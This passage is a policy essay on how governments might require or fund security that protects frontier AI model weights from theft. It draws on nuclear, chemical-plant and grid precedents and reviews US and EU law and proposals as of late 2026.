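The mandatory model would sort developers into tiers by the computing power they use for training. Those in the top tier would need a plan for stopping state attackers and would face regular audits and break-in tests by government teams. For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day, up to around 2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 billion, which is less than the $2.1 billion it saves each year by ignoring the rule. Fines of that size can enforce cheap measures, but to enforce expensive ones the regulator would need the model's other penalty, the power to halt training or deployment.

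The second approach uses the government's buying power. It reaches only developers that want federal business, and it can easily protect only the copy of a model that agencies use. Agencies already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, and Mitch and colleagues note that the full set of controls on those services doesn't extend to the developer's internal systems. A thief would go after the copy on those systems instead, so a contract condition does little for outsiders unless it covers every copy.

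The industry model has precedents in payment cards and the electric grid, where one careless firm can hurt all the others. The grid's standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies didn't follow them. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made them enforceable. When one AI developer has a leak, its rivals also lose some business, but in the scenario that justifies SL5, most of the harm falls on people outside the industry. A consortium would probably choose the level of security that suits its members, which is too low for everyone else.

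Chemical plants are a closer parallel to model weights, because a plant's owner would suffer only part of the harm from an attack. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. From 2007 the federal government required such plants to meet 18 security goals, such as deterring theft, and let each site decide how. The rules applied only to plants that held at least a set amount of a dangerous chemical.

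Government auditors found in 2020 that the department in charge of this scheme had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. The law behind the scheme expired in 2023, so the agency can no longer enforce it. A mandate for model weights would need more upkeep, because methods of stealing weights change much faster than methods of breaking into a chemical store.

The other regimes show that companies can't be trusted to assess their own compliance. The Defense Department used to take contractors' word that they met its security rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, some contractors lacked even multifactor login, which RAND places at SL1. Health regulators found widespread failures when they began checking hospitals and insurers instead of waiting for complaints.

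### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear plants are the clearest example of a line between what the owner must pay for and what the state must do. An operator can't run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can suspend or revoke it. To keep the licence, the operator must defend against the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be able to stop. The published version includes cyberattacks and one or more teams of well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicle bombs, possibly helped by an insider. The operator pays for the guards, the barriers and the exercises in which mock attackers try to get in.

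Section 50.13 of the NRC's regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), limits this duty. It excuses applicants from taking measures specifically against attacks by the country's enemies, private persons as well as foreign governments, or against the effects of weapons used in America's defence.

The rule grew out of a dispute over the Turkey Point reactors in southern Florida. An opponent of the plant argued that its design should allow for an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, answered that the armed forces and security agencies were responsible for protecting the country from enemies, and that making each plant withstand a military attack was impractical. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The NRC has kept the exemption and added it to its rules for newer kinds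 of licence, including the rule headed *Attacks and destructive acts*.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics wanted nuclear plants to defend themselves against hijacked airliners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to add air attacks to the design basis threat, which defines the attacks a plant must be able to stop. It argued that a plant has to stop only what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2009.

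In the same year the NRC did impose a requirement on companies that design new reactors. Under its *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors*, an applicant must assess the damage a large airliner crash would do to the plant and include features that avoid or reduce it as far as is practical. The NRC still classes such a crash as "beyond-design-basis". So the operator pays in full to stop a commando raid, the state is responsible for stopping the aeroplane, and the designer must make the building better able to survive a crash.

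### Could SL3 and SL5 be divided the same way?

One appealing way to split the cost is for the developer to pay for stopping criminals and insiders (SL3) and the government to pay for stopping the most capable states (SL5). The RAND study leans slightly toward this split. Its mandatory model aims at SL3 and SL4, and only its contract model, for developers whose systems handle secret government data, includes the equivalent of SL5.

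But the exemption for reactors covers an unlikely attack, because a foreign government that attacked a reactor would start a war, and the threat of retaliation deters it. Foreign governments steal industrial secrets all the time, often without being caught, so a similar exemption for AI developers would excuse them from defending against the attackers most likely to succeed.

The armed forces can guard the airspace above a reactor without going inside, but defending a company's network requires access to it. A government that took over this job would therefore need its own staff and equipment inside the laboratory. Many researchers and foreign customers would object, with some reason, because the same access would let officials watch what the company does.

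A developer also can't tell who is attacking, because the early stages of a state operation look like those of a crime. The defences against the two overlap as well. The NRC's practice suggests drawing the line at what a private organisation can reasonably stop, rather than at the attacker's nationality. By that test the developer should pay for SL4 as well as SL3, because the state operations that SL4 is meant to stop happen constantly and developers can buy much of what it requires.

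The government's share would then be the work that only a government can do. It can vet staff against its own records, warn companies about particular attackers, test defences with the tools spies really use, and punish states that steal weights. The aircraft rule suggests how to handle the parts of SL5 that are built into a data centre. A similar rule could require developers to plan new data centres with isolated zones and limits on outgoing data, where practical, so that the country can reach SL5 quickly if it decides it needs to.

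The argument for using public money to cover the remaining cost, that of running SL5, is weaker than it looks. Suppose a dangerous model is worth $2 billion a year to its developer and customers together, and keeping it secure costs $3 billion a year. Society is better off without that model, and the developer would build it only if someone else paid for the security. The government should pay when it wants the model for its own purposes, as it does for classified work at defence contractors. A company that builds such a model to sell should pay for the security itself.

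### What the law requires in December 2026

No American law requires a developer to reach a particular security level. A company that doesn't take "reasonable measures" to protect its secrets loses the right to sue under trade-secret law, but it doesn't break any rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a threshold of computing power. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company chooses the level of protection, so a firm that described modest security and delivered it would comply.

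SB 53's reporting rule also has a gap, because unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A state that copied a model and used it quietly would not trigger a report under that heading, though this is the kind of theft the public most needs the government to know about.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It broadly follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days.

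The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and the hardware they run on, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice. Under its security chapter, a company must set a goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including at least its own insiders and outsiders not working for a state, and put measures in place to meet that goal.

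The code doesn't require the goal to include foreign governments. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This fits the earlier finding that guarding a model does little good once anyone can download a better one. But the exemption relies on an accurate comparison, and a model that is worse overall could still be better at hacking.

The main new American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anybody gets hurt, which would close the gap in California's rule. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license outside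 auditors and have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Those requirements could include a real security standard, although the bill does not set its level.

An earlier House draft from June would also have told the Government Accountability Office to audit the protection of model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reported. But it would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), so states could not have made up for the federal standard if it turned out weak.

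LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in Washington had largely stalled by the end of November, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. An older Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, went further than the current ones by including cybersecurity standards for frontier developers, but it never became law.

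### What the developers propose

In its June framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026) asks Congress to require a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise". This is close to the right test, because those consequences include harm to outsiders. Developers would describe the programme publicly in general terms, give a government agency the details on request, run regular break-in tests and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, whether or not it had injured anyone.

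The framework doesn't specify a security level or an attacker that the programme must stop, and the developer makes the first judgement about what security the consequences warrant. Its civil penalties cover failing to run evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents, but not weak security. It recommends public money for independent evaluators but doesn't specify who should pay for SL5.

Anthropic's later proposals move away from this subject. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Safety advocates were furious, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic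 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

The legislation Amodei outlined in November has five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. Protecting weights isn't one of them, although his proposed waiting period depends on it. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic so far.

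Developers have a commercial reason to want a common security rule, because each can pass much of the cost of SL4 on to customers if its rivals have to pay too. It is a little surprising that they haven't pushed harder for one. They may fear that a regulator would require a level they can't yet reach.

### Objections to mandates and subsidies

Security has large fixed costs, which take up a larger share of revenue at small companies. A $3 billion programme would take 6 percent of revenue at a developer that earns $50 billion a year and 60 percent at one that earns $5 billion. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that the rules for handling defence information keep them out of government work. Most proposals address this with a size threshold. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," said Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, in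 Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A revenue threshold is fair to small firms but doesn't track the danger, since a thief gains as much from a small company's model as from an equally capable one at a large company. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the June draft covered only developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic would add any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which would cover a company that keeps its best model for internal use and sells little. Small developers could also rent space in a secure data centre. A firm that can't afford even that probably shouldn't hold a model that needs it, just as a small firm shouldn't store explosives if it can't do so safely.

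Critics also expect the largest companies to shape the rules to suit themselves. They could ask for strict rules that new competitors can't meet, or for weak rules that head off stronger ones. Recent evidence points to the second. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) argued that the leaked draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. An industry group wrote the electric grid's standards and left out some of the practices that a leading standards body recommended. Regulators still need companies' advice, because only the companies know how their systems work. But an agency can take that advice and still decide for itself which attackers a developer must be able to stop.

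The objection from secrecy is harder to answer, because a laboratory that admits few people is difficult for outsiders to check, and a developer could cite security to hide a problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose confidential audits, similar to those of accountants who see a company's books and publish only their opinion. Auditors would assess protection against model theft along with other risks. A few of them would review the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality terms. Full findings would go to the developer's board and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a summary.

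This seems workable for security rules, but each auditor with deep access is another person a spy could bribe or trick, so auditors would need the same vetting as staff. Brundage and colleagues also concede that the two most demanding of their four grades of audit aren't feasible yet, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the company.

Rules can also lead developers to spend their security budgets on paperwork. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as box-ticking and assume they are safe once they have finished. A developer could spend $100 million on documents without making its weights any harder to steal. The best protection against this is to test the defences by attacking them. Teams from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already do this for defence contractors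 at no charge, and their reports are much harder to fake than a checklist.

Testing requires a competent agency. Health regulators lost 30 percent of their investigative staff between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a proposal for compulsory testing before release would bind companies only as far as the agency could keep up. Staffing should be much easier for AI, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Two hundred specialists at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, compared with the $6 billion a year that society loses in the example when the developer skips the $3 billion step.

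Finally, taxpayers may resent paying to protect the profits of some of the richest companies in the world. In the 90 percent subsidy example, the developer's own costs, including its expected losses from theft, fall from $532 million to $190 million a year. The public still comes out ahead, because the $810 million subsidy reduces the expected harm to outsiders by about $1.9 billion a year. But a mandate would give outsiders the same protection without the subsidy, provided the developer can afford it and doesn't move its work to a country with weaker rules.

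One possible compromise is to follow the NRC, which recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so the government does the work and the industry pays. A fee on frontier developers could fund vetting, hostile testing and intelligence warnings in the same way. If the fee rose with the danger of the models a company holds, it would also give the company a reason to consider whether it needs to build the next one.
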